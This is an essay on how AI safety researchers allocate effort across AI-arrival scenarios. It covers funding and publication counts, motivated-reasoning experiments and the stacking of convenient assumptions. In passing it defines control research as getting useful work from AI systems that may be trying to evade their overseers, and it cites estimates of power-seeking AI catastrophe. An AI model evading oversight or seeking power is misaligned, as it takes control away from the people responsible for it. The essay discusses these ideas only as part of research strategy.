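These models explain why popular areas attract somewhat too many people better than they explain why nearly everyone would choose the same one. When people share credit, each newcomer makes a popular area less rewarding, which discourages others from joining. If the 100 people in the first example shared credit equally within each scenario, 57 would choose A and 43 would choose B, which is one person away from the best split and makes a negligible difference to the outcome.

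Stronger crowding requires rewards that grow as more people join. Careers in AI safety partly work like this. Training fellowships are among the main ways into technical research, and many of them accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Fellows need experienced supervisors, who are scarce, so they tend to study what the available supervisors study. A few years later, they may supervise the same kind of work. If nobody senior works on scenario B, a newcomer may find it hard to start there, even with a good argument for it.

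Any of these causes can lead many people to choose the same scenario, but how they react to news will depend on the cause. People who reason alike will all switch together when a new forecast changes which scenario their reasoning favors. In a cascade, where people chose a scenario because others had, they may abandon it. People who followed jobs and supervisors will mostly stay until the jobs shift to another scenario.

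### When a crowd is the right choice

Some work achieves nothing until enough people are doing it. Suppose neither A nor B produces results with fewer than 60 people. The 56/44 split that was best under logarithmic returns now achieves nothing, so the group should put at least 60 people in one scenario. Returns may look like this for a laboratory that needs expensive computers and a team of engineers, or for a campaign that needs enough support to pass a law.

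People who work on the same problem can also make one another more productive by sharing tools, checking results and training newcomers, so the rewards for joining a crowd partly reflect a real benefit. Whether the extra output makes up for diminishing returns probably varies a lot between kinds of work.

How crowded a scenario looks also depends on when someone counts the people working on it. In the earlier example, where AI arrives in either eight or sixteen years, the plan that gave both dates equal work overall had nobody preparing for the later date in year three. That plan only works if the later problem can wait, and it often can't when the work has steps that must be done in order.

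Finally, the relevant total includes effort by people outside the field. If governments and universities mostly plan for slow change, a small group that prepares entirely for rapid change could be making the overall effort more balanced.

### What the counts of people and papers show

The available data doesn't show whether AI safety work is actually crowded into one scenario. Several people have counted researchers, papers and money, but they sorted the results by organisation, research method or funder. Apparently nobody has published a count by scenario or surveyed people in the field about which scenario their work is for. Delaney noted in 2026 that it could be interesting to analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes towards different timelines.

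About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical work and 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. These figures come from a list of organisations and rough estimates of how many people at each work on safety. They leave out many academics and count each organisation under a single research area. For example, all 40 people counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

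The annual *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an Arb Research project, collects about 800 links and sorts them by method. It lists 57 outputs from attempts to make current models misbehave, 44 from sparse coding, a branch of interpretability, and 2 from training language models to explain their own workings. It also estimates that more than 500 people work, "in some sense", on adjusting models by correcting their output. That is nearly the other count's total for all of technical AI safety, so these totals depend heavily on who is included.

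ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of these as AI safety papers, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability was the largest area, with 657 papers, followed by training methods for alignment, with 457. Only 9 papers were about control, which means safely getting useful work from AI systems even if they are trying to evade their overseers.

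An area can look neglected because its researchers don't submit to the venues being counted. Safety researchers publish much of their work outside conferences, so someone who looked only at conferences would conclude that almost nobody works on control, even though the *Shallow review* lists 22 control outputs for 2025 alone.

Even a perfect count of papers by method would be weak evidence of which scenarios researchers choose. An interpretability paper might help engineers check a model next year or contribute to a theory that takes twenty years to finish. The author may have had either in mind, or neither. Many authors may never have considered a leverage argument. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at these conferences had a verifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did.

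### What the money shows

Funding data shows more clearly who decides. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each major funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
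| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven others | about $32m | about $138m |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided about 72% of the 2025 total. Its expected share for 2026 is about 54%, but this figure is less reliable. The $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general, including biosecurity, and the OpenAI Foundation hasn't published a list of its AI safety grants. Some money also appears twice in the table because funders give to one another.

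*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that a field's dependence on its largest funder matters more than the number of funders. It puts Coefficient Giving's contribution to AI safety at at least ten times that of almost any other funder. That roughly fits the 2025 figures, in which only Longview gave more than a tenth as much as Coefficient Giving.

Some of the smaller funders also share donors with the largest. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Different people evaluate the applications, so funders with the same donor may still judge them differently, but there are fewer independent sources of money than the table suggests. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) found that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation,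 the big funders had been in the field for a long time.

None of this shows that the money is going to one scenario. A single funder who controlled all 100 people in the first example would have no reason to put them all in A, because it could see that B was empty. A hundred small funders who each backed the best-looking scenario would put everyone in A. But if one large funder misjudges a scenario's leverage, it will misdirect most of the field's money.

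Coefficient Giving takes early arrival seriously. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* warns that transformative AI may arrive soon and puts the funder's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024. Manifund puts the funder's 2025 commitments in the same areas at $351 million. Coefficient Giving also has a team for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon, according to its profile of Claire Zabel, who leads the team.

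Beliefs about timelines have also changed how some grantmakers work. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a team of grantmakers explains that as its timelines shortened, it spent more effort finding founders for projects nobody had proposed. Looking for gaps is in one respect the opposite of herding, but the team uses its own timelines to decide what counts as a gap.

Other spending makes more sense if there is time for it to produce results. Research fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, many of them early in their careers. Coefficient Giving funds training and mentorship programmes, and the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years. A funder certain that AI would transform the world by 2028 would probably spend less on beginners. These examples show that the field hasn't put all its resources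 into preparing for the earliest scenario, but they don't show whether it has struck the right balance between earlier and later ones.

### Is the field already betting on early arrival?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the world as a whole does too little to prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI, and he wants governments, universities and civil society to do more. But he believes that people who already work on making AI go well are hedging strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. His evidence is that he sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know about all the work being done.

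The number of appeals for a kind of work is weak evidence of how much of it is being done, since people may appeal for it because too few are doing it. Someone who believes that AI will arrive in three years also has more reason to write an urgent post than someone who expects it in twenty.

A commenter on Ord's essay agreed that people should plan for a wide range of AI arrival dates but thought that safety workers hedge too little against the early ones. The commenter had seen almost no research reports on problems other than alignment that explained how to solve them if timelines were short. The commenter also thought that too much work went into solving alignment and too little into slowing AI down. If AI arrives soon, there may not be time to solve alignment, so slowing it down could be the better plan.

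Part of this disagreement is about what counts as preparing for early arrival. Suppose a researcher believes AI will arrive in three years but starts an alignment project that would need ten. Her project counts as work on short timelines if it is classified by the scenario she has in mind, but as work on long timelines if it is classified by the scenario in which it could succeed. If most projects were like hers, researchers could discuss early arrival constantly and still be badly prepared for it.

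Another commenter argued that most people should focus on short timelines even if the field already leans that way. He put the probability that AI research and development would be fully automated at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also expected work on short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI came later, and work on long timelines to be less useful if AI came early. If he is right, crowding into the early scenario does less harm than the two-scenario example suggests, because some of the work in A also helps in B. Suppose each person in A does half as much good in B as someone working there directly. If all 100 choose A, they achieve 4.6 in A and 0.8 × ln(51), or about 3.1, in B. The total is 7.8, compared with 4.6 if work in A did not help in B.

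## Choosing scenarios that suit one's own skills

A researcher who has spent eight years on interpretability has a personal stake in her estimates of each scenario's leverage. If safety depends on interpretability, she keeps her job, her colleagues and the use of what she has learned, whereas if it depends on treaties between governments, she will have to start again as a beginner.

Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where people's wishes influence their conclusions. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed that people who want a particular conclusion rely on the beliefs and ways of weighing evidence that are most likely to lead to it, but can reach it only if they can build a justification that seems reasonable. If Kunda is right, wishes should have more influence where the evidence is vague. For example, a researcher can easily find a respectable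 argument that her field is twice as useful as a colleague thinks, because usefulness is harder to check than, say, a bank balance.

Thinking carefully doesn't necessarily prevent this. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, law professor Dan Kahan says that goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some studies have found this in expert scientists.

### Four small adjustments

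Someone comparing scenarios may multiply four factors: her credence in the scenario, its tractability (how much progress a given effort would make), its neglectedness (how little effort others are making) and her personal fit (how much more she could do than a typical worker). The last three make up her leverage. If she raises each factor by 30%, the product becomes about 2.9 times as large.

| Factor | Neutral estimate | Raised by 30% |
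|---|---|---|
| Credence | 20% | 26% |
| Tractability | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Neglectedness | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Personal fit | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Product | 0.60 | 1.71 |

Nobody would find any single figure in the right-hand column outrageous, but the product is about 2.9 times as high. If she also divides each of a rival scenario's factors by 1.3, the ratio between the two scenarios shifts by a factor of about 8.

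Random errors distort the product less than motivated errors do, because they partly cancel out, while motivated errors all point the same way and compound. If each factor were typically wrong by 30% in a random direction, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.7.

Many decisions are close enough for much smaller errors to matter. The researcher with two projects valued the two-year one at 1.0 and the ten-year one at 0.8. If she likes building tools and has overrated each of the four factors for the two-year project by 6%, those errors account for its whole lead.

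She can also count her skills twice, by rating monitoring as tractable because she finds it easy and then multiplying by a high figure for personal fit. To avoid this, she has to estimate tractability for a typical worker and include her own ability only in personal fit.

### Experiments with randomly chosen sides

People's beliefs often match their interests, but that alone doesn't show that interests distort beliefs, because people may choose interests that match what they already think. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by assigning people a side at random.

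*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which 98 MBA students negotiated in pairs over a mock lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. The experimenters randomly made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and gave both the same 27 pages of evidence. A real judge had read the same material and awarded $30,560, which the students didn't know. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award, with a reward for a close guess.

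In the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than defendants. That gap is about 70% of the actual award, even though both sides had the same evidence and a reason to be accurate. The gap also seemed to affect whether pairs settled. Across the whole experiment, it averaged $6,562 in pairs who settled and $41,800 in pairs who didn't.

The experimenters asked students in the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. Their average gap was only $4,676, and 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. But the sample was small and the standard error was larger than the gap itself, so a moderate bias may have remained. In earlier work, the same researchers found that telling people about the bias made no difference. People who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to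 think they were immune themselves.

It also seems to matter when people learn their role. For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues used the same lawsuit, but told some participants their side before they read the evidence and others only afterwards. Participants who knew their side while reading settled less often. The researchers had expected this because they thought it would be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) likewise attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. An AI safety researcher nearly always learns her specialism before she reads the arguments about leverage, so she is in the same position as the participants who knew their side while reading.

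Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. They also found fewer settlements when people knew their role before reading, but the effect was much smaller. Their Bayesian analysis of the old and new results combined gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They still judged the replication successful, and found that the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the drop in settlements. I take this as modest support for the direction of the effect and a reason to distrust its original size.

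The evidence is stronger for people's predictions, which matter more here than whether they settle. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used data from 391 students in his law classes between 2016 and 2019. The students argued a real insider-trading case in groups of three, with one for the government, one for the defendant and one as a judge, and then predicted who would win in the Supreme Court. About 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with about 40% of the student judges and 20% of those who had argued for the defendant.

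Most of the students had learned their role less than an hour earlier. In the last two terms, Spamann reminded a randomly chosen half of the students to answer as neutral observers rather than advocates. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

None of these people were estimating the leverage of AI scenarios. In his lecture slides on the lawsuit experiments, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) notes that the participants were inexperienced, had little at stake, and may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Spamann's students also had to argue their side before predicting, which can itself change what people believe. But a safety researcher has far more invested in her field than a student has in a half-hour role, and she will never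 have a judge's ruling to check her estimates against.

A subtler form of the bias affects which comparisons people make. Babcock and Loewenstein review a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which researchers asked each side which other districts were comparable. Each side tended to name districts that favoured its own position. AI safety researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether AI is more like nuclear weapons, where treaties mattered, or aviation, where engineers learned from crashes. A diplomat and an engineer can each pick the precedent that makes their own work look decisive without getting any facts wrong.

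### Suspicious convergence

These biases are hard to notice in oneself, but the conclusions they produce can look odd. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines a man called Oliver who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver says that giving to the opera is best for that too. Lewis finds this surprising because the best option for one purpose is usually not the best for another. He suspects Oliver started from his enthusiasm for opera and looked for reasons afterwards.

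Something similar can happen when a researcher changes her mind about timelines. Suppose she started a theoretical research programme in 2018 because she expected advanced AI in thirty years and thought that left time for theory. By 2026 she expects it within five years. She now argues that theory is the best use of that time because nobody else is working on it. Her new argument may be right, but her original reason for the programme no longer applies, and it would be a coincidence if a different reason supported the same work.

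When one option is best for two purposes, how big a coincidence that is depends on how closely the purposes are related and how many alternatives there are. Suppose each option has two normally distributed scores, one for its value if timelines are long and one for its value if they are short, with a correlation of 0.5. With two options, the best one for long timelines is also the best for short ones about 67% of the time. With three options, this falls to about 53%, and it keeps falling as more are added. Convergence is therefore hardly suspicious when there are only two options, but someone choosing among twenty kinds of safety work should expect it much less often.

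Even closely related goals can have different best options. Replacing fossil fuels helps with both climate change and air pollution, but taking sulphur out of diesel does a lot for the air and little for the climate. So a researcher can often defend her work as useful on both long and short timelines, even when she would struggle to defend it as the best work on both.

We can also estimate how suspicious to be when a researcher recommends her current work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she is rationalising, in which case she will recommend it 95% of the time. If she is reasoning carefully, she will recommend it 20% of the time. Her recommendation then raises the chance that she is rationalising to 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.14), or about 67%. But years of practice may have made her current work the right choice for her. If she would recommend it 70% of the time when reasoning carefully, the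 chance rises only to about 37%.

The argument can apply to a whole field. In the LessWrong comments on *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, one reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research, helped create the site partly to persuade people that funding such research was the best use of resources. The reader found it a little concerning that so many arguments on the site reached that conclusion, but didn't necessarily disagree with it. The comments also include a reminder that "suspicious" doesn't mean "wrong". A forum founded to spread a conclusion will attract people who find arguments for it persuasive, so their agreement is weak evidence, even if they all reason honestly.

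Some people think Lewis's warning is easy to overuse. The post *convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* argues that it would not be surprising or suspicious if the same actions were best whether or not one gives great moral weight to the distant future, as longtermists do. It doesn't claim that they are. Similarly, a good monitoring tool might be valuable on several timelines for the same reason, namely that companies need to see what their systems are doing. Convergence is more suspicious when each scenario needs a new argument for the same conclusion.

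### The streetlight effect

People can also end up working on convenient problems because it is easier to get results on them. This is known as the streetlight effect, after a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the dark but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

The drunk's strategy is sometimes right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the light and an 80% chance that they are in the dark. An hour spent searching the right place will find them 90% of the time under the light, but only 10% of the time in the dark. He has an 18% chance of success under the light and an 8% chance in the dark, so he should start under the light.

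Suppose he searches for an hour and finds nothing. The chance that the keys are under the light is now 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%. Another hour there would have a 2.2% chance of success, while an hour in the dark would have nearly 10%, so he should move. He makes a mistake if he stays because searching under the light is comfortable, or if he decides that the keys must be there because that is where he has been looking.

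A failed search is harder to notice in AI safety than in the joke about looking for lost keys under the streetlight. An experiment on today's models can produce a publishable result within months, and a result feels like progress whether or not it bears on the systems that will be dangerous. In a 2024 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that researchers in his field tend to turn away from the hardest problems towards ones where they can make visible progress, and then find reasons why the easier work matters.

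His *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives a reason to expect the neglected problems to be the important ones. The faults most likely to survive ordinary trial and error are those that nobody can see, which are also the hardest to study. On that view, easy results are a sign that extra work on a problem matters less.

People who experiment on current models can reply that they have to start somewhere, and that methods developed on today's systems may carry over to later ones. They may also believe that advanced AI will arrive soon and resemble what companies already build, in which case they can already study much of what matters.

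That reply uses the argument from predictability, which is a good reason to think that effort achieves more if timelines are short, but isn't evidence that they are. A researcher who thinks early arrival is more likely because current models are convenient to study makes the same mistake as a drunk who believes his keys are under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

### What skills can change

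Skills affect leverage, so two people can agree about every probability and still rightly prepare for different scenarios. For example, an engineer and a funder might both put 30% on AI arriving early and 70% on it arriving late, but the engineer's skills might be more useful in one scenario and the funder's in the other.

| Person | Effect if early | Effect if late | Value of preparing for early arrival | Value of preparing for late arrival |
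|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 6 | 2 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Funder | 2 | 5 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 |

The engineer should prepare for early arrival and the funder for late arrival, for the same reasons MacAskill and Taylor advise experienced researchers and funders differently. Neither person needs to convince the other that their scenario is more likely.

Now suppose the engineer is less useful than she hoped and would have an effect of only 4 if AI arrives early. Preparing for early arrival is then worth 1.2, less than the 1.4 from preparing for late arrival. If she raises her credence in early arrival from 30% to 40%, the values become 1.6 and 1.2, and she can keep preparing for early arrival. Her skills should inform her estimate of the effect she would have, but not her credence, because whether AI arrives early doesn't depend on what she is good at.

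A researcher's knowledge is different from her skills. If she has spent years building AI systems, she may have learned something about how fast they improve, and she is right to use it when estimating how likely advanced AI is to arrive early. But if it is real evidence, it should also change a funder's estimate once she explains it. If her reasons persuade only people whose work depends on early arrival, they are probably not very good.

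Her choices can also affect which scenario happens, for instance if she campaigns for a law that delays advanced AI. She should then count any reduction in risk from the delay as an effect of the campaign. Her influence over the scenario still gives her no reason to start with a different credence from other people who have the same evidence.

Existing skills matter more when timelines are short, because there is less time to learn new ones. Suppose a researcher would need a year of retraining to move to another field, and would then be as productive there as she is now. With four years left, she would get only three years of work in the new field, so each would have to be worth at least a third more than a year in her present one. With twenty years left, each would have to be worth only about 5% more. Someone who would rather not retrain therefore has a motive to believe that timelines are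 short.

She may also exaggerate how specialised she is. An interpretability researcher can usually write code, design experiments and supervise junior staff, all of which are useful in other fields. If she gives herself full credit for experience in her own field and treats herself as a novice in every other, she will overstate how much she would lose by switching.

Enjoyment can count too, because people usually do better work on problems that interest them. The size of that improvement belongs in a researcher's estimate of her work's effect. Enjoyment might make her 20% more productive, but that is unlikely to justify choosing a scenario where the same work would achieve a tenth as much.

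### Do specialists believe in the threats they study?

If people's skills influenced only how much they could achieve in each scenario, interpretability researchers and policy specialists with the same evidence should on average give the scenarios the same probabilities. No survey seems to compare safety researchers' probability estimates by specialism closely enough to test this.

The closest evidence comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, in which specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI much higher than generalist forecasters with strong track records did. Motivated reasoning could explain this gap, but the specialists may instead know more, or they may have become specialists because they were already worried.

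The same puzzle arises with practising lawyers, whose predictions about their own cases leaned towards their own side in a study Spamann cites. He notes that this doesn't show taking a side changed their views, since lawyers have some choice over which side they work for. In his own experiment, he assigned sides at random and a 30-point gap still appeared, so a role can change a prediction. But the experiment doesn't measure how much of the lean among practising lawyers comes from their role.

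People choose their specialisms in AI safety, and many probably choose one because they already fear the threat it deals with. Asking newcomers for their credences before they choose, and again two years later, would help show whether the work changes their beliefs. Fellowships might come closer to an experiment, because two applicants with similar interests can end up with supervisors in different areas depending on who had a free place. If their credences then moved apart, each towards the threat their supervisor studies, the work would probably be influencing their beliefs.

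Even that would not show whether they had learned something or had begun to believe what suited them. If they had learned something, they should be able to pass it on, and their credences should converge again once they had compared notes.

Specialists could also unintentionally overrate the threat they study. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after people leave the role and no longer gain from it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who persuades a client to keep her firm by explaining how it can help the client succeed. Those reasons come to mind more easily when she later judges whether the client will survive, and they are likely to influence her report. A researcher who has written ten grant applications about one threat will remember the arguments for taking it seriously better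 than the arguments against, even if her next job doesn't depend on it.

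## Combining several act-as-if assumptions

An interpretability researcher learns that her tools will probably stop working if AI companies change how they build their systems. She reasons that if they do, nobody will be able to check the new systems and humanity is lost anyway, so she decides she may as well assume they won't.

This is a leverage argument in which one scenario has zero leverage. If that figure is right, she loses nothing by ignoring the scenario.

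But she can reason the same way about other problems. She assumes managers would listen to a warning from her tools, because otherwise humanity is lost whatever she does. For the same reason, she assumes the tools will be ready before a dangerous system arrives. Each assumption looks harmless on its own, but her plan now works only if all three are true.

### What each extra assumption costs

Suppose someone plans as if four independent assumptions are true, when each has a 40% chance of being true. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, the first assumption holds in 400. The first two both hold in 160, the first three in 64, and all four in about 26, or about 2.6% of futures. A plan that works only in those 26 must have about 39 times as much effect there as a plan that works in every future to be worth the same.

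Assumptions about AI are usually more closely connected than that. If one of today's leading companies builds the first dangerous system, for example, it will probably use something like today's methods. Suppose the first assumption still has a 40% chance, but each later one has a conditional probability of 70%, meaning a 70% chance given that all the earlier ones are true. The number of futures left after each assumption is then 400, 280, 196 and 137.

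| Assumptions | All hold, if independent | Effect needed | All hold, if linked | Effect needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times | 40% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 16% | 6 times | 28% | 3.6 times |
| 3 | 6.4% | 16 times | 19.6% | 5 times |
| 4 | 2.6% | 39 times | 13.7% | 7 times |

Each linked assumption might still be true in only 400 of the 1,000 futures. But the number of futures in which all of them are true is higher than it would be for unlinked assumptions, because linked assumptions tend to be true in the same futures.

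Links between assumptions can also make them less likely to all be true. A theorist may assume that AI will arrive late enough for her to finish her theory, and that it will resemble today's systems closely enough for the theory to apply. If each assumption has a 40% chance on its own, but late arrival cuts the chance of resemblance to 20%, the chance that both are true is 8%, compared with 16% if they were independent.

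With each added assumption, the claim that humanity is "lost anyway" also has to be more accurate. With one assumption that is 40% likely to be true, the futures she ignores offer more total value only if effort there achieves over two-thirds as much as in the futures she plans for. With four such independent assumptions, effort there needs to achieve only about 3% as much, which hardly anyone could tell from no effect.

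### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky criticised this reasoning in a post on 1 April 2022, which announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation he co-founded, would pursue "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke. But Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote the reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

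Yudkowsky thought humanity would almost certainly fail to make advanced AI safe. Even so, he told people not to pretend that their favourite scheme would work. In practice, he argued, people who make one convenient assumption make another each time they meet an unwelcome fact, usually without noticing. Before long, they are planning for a world nothing like the real one. If an expected-utility argument did justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, he wrote, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever".

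The formula depends on the probability that all the assumptions are true, not on how many there are, so it doesn't set a limit of one. Three assumptions that each have a 90% chance given the earlier ones have a 73% chance of all being true, whereas a single assumption may have only a 5% chance. The limit makes more sense as a safeguard for people who lose count of their assumptions.

He also doubted that the assumed world would be the one where humanity survives. He accepted that he might be wrong in some way that makes the problem easier, but he thought it was unlikely to be the way somebody's plan required. He thought the people best able to take advantage of such a surprise would be those who had kept working from what they believed to be true.

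Yudkowsky expected many of these plans to fail even if their assumptions were true. He argued that in a field this difficult and untested, a scheme that looks 40% likely to work has no chance in practice. That claim is surely too strong as a general rule, but the optimizer's curse gives some support to a weaker version, because people adopt the schemes that look best to them.

Finally, he warned that such schemes often do harm, because their inventors dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. Suppose a plan that depends on the four independent assumptions does as much harm when any of them fails as the all-purpose plan does good. To match the all-purpose plan's expected value, it then needs about 77 times that plan's effect in the assumed world, rather than 39 times.

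MIRI repeated the warning in a later strategy update, after it had put policy and communications ahead of research. It wrote that giving up would be a mistake, but so would "piling on optimistic assumptions". A MIRI staff member explained online what kind of research MIRI wanted instead. He preferred projects that would probably fail but would help a lot in the most likely world if they succeeded. He thought nearly everyone working full-time on the problem was relying on unrealistically optimistic assumptions, so their work could only help in an easier world. He accepted that the field should put some effort into both kinds of work.

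The formula alone doesn't explain this preference, because a 5% chance of success in a world we're sure of is worth the same as certain success in a world with 5% credence. The two differ when many people are working. If 100 researchers try different approaches, each with an independent 5% chance of success, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one succeeds. If all 100 depend on the same 5% assumption, there is a 95% chance that they all fail. Real approaches would overlap, which would narrow the gap, but adding researchers still can't reduce the risk that a shared assumption is false.

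### How likely do people think their convenient assumptions are?

The arithmetic helps only if people assign honest probabilities to their assumptions. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* describes an informal exercise in which three junior alignment researchers played the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally experiment as they go, but these three had to write a complete plan first and give a probability for each step.

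Each of them thought the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they chose a new assumption and again said about 70%, although one of them went down to 60%. All nine of their predictions were wrong. If the assumptions had really been about 70% likely and independent, the chance of that would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

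Three people playing a deliberately counterintuitive game can't show how often safety researchers make this mistake. A later group that included more experienced people seemed to do better: one solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability. Still, the first three found out within minutes that they were wrong, an advantage that safety researchers lack. They had also said aloud that they wouldn't normally have thought the assumption likely, so their 70% estimate seems to have come from needing it to be true.

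Errors of this size matter a lot when someone combines assumptions. If a plan depends on four independent assumptions and the planner gives each a 70% chance of being true, she will conclude that the plan has a 24% chance of applying. If the right figure for each is 40%, the actual chance is about 2.6%, so she has overestimated it by a factor of about nine.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also make a claim look much less likely than it is. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* uses an example from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at best a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each.

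By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied at most 25% for the last two stages. According to the article, 2% might have been a reasonable forecast at the start, but Silver probably failed to imagine how much he would have learned about Trump and Republican voters if Trump passed the first four stages.

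The article describes two other ways people underestimate a probability. One is listing stages that aren't necessary. Silver's sixth stage, for example, was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump already had enough delegates. The other is avoiding probabilities close to 0% or 100%, which means that anyone can make a claim look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

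The same dispute has arisen over AI risk. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog divided the case for an AI catastrophe into five stages and gave them probabilities of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%. The product is 2.6%, which happens to match the figure for the four independent assumptions above. He said he had avoided the fallacy by making each probability conditional on the earlier stages. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that saying the probabilities were conditional wasn't enough. He thought the blogger had underrated the later stages, and that the five stages didn't properly cover other routes to catastrophe, such as humanity gradually losing power as AI systems outcompete it.

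Small changes to the blogger's figures would change the result a lot. If he raised each of the three middle ones by 20 percentage points, the result would quadruple to about 11%.

The answer can also depend on which outcome someone divides into stages. Harms pointed out that to survive advanced AI for a century, humanity has to survive every year of it. If someone gives each year a 99% chance because that sounds reasonable, the chance of catastrophe over the century is 63%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a similar concern about a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, suggesting that asking what humanity must do to reach safety, rather than what must go wrong, could produce a higher estimate of the risk.

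Pessimists can make the same mistake when they argue that safety is unlikely. In the dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, one character argues that two dozen things will change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that nobody could deal with them all on the first try. The other asks whether this is another multiple stage fallacy. If someone splits a claim that is really 90% likely into 24 parts and gives each an independent 95% chance, they will conclude that the claim is only 29% likely. To get back to 90%, they would have to give each part about a 99.6% chance, which sounds overconfident.

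A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that the equation for multiplying conditional probabilities is true. People go wrong when they put the wrong numbers into it or treat optional steps as necessary.

Some people think dividing a claim into stages usually helps. Yudkowsky criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his figures were already conditional and that going through the steps helps people avoid unrealistic plans. He also said businesses do well when they predict sales by multiplying the share of customers who complete each step. But businesses can measure those shares from past customers, while nobody can measure the probabilities of the steps to an AI catastrophe that way.

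Carlsmith multiplied probabilities to estimate about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, he raised this estimate to over 10% a year later. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he accepted that multiple-stage fallacies were a real concern, but noted that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires.

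A leverage argument often doesn't break its claim into separate assumptions. The interpretability researcher never multiplied the probabilities of her assumptions, because she dealt with each problem separately and then forgot about it. She needs to multiply them, but she should also check whether each assumption is necessary and how likely it would be if the others were true.

### Playing to your outs

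Ladish accepted much of Yudkowsky's argument but thought that people would work harder if they "played to their outs". In card games, outs are the draws that could still let a losing player win. A good *Magic: The Gathering* player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage, works out what their outs are and plays as if one of them is coming.

That sounds like the reasoning Yudkowsky warned against, but Ladish said he wasn't telling people to assume that some unlikely scheme would work. He thought he and Yudkowsky had the same strategy and differed only in mindset. To him, "dying with dignity" suggested a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting.

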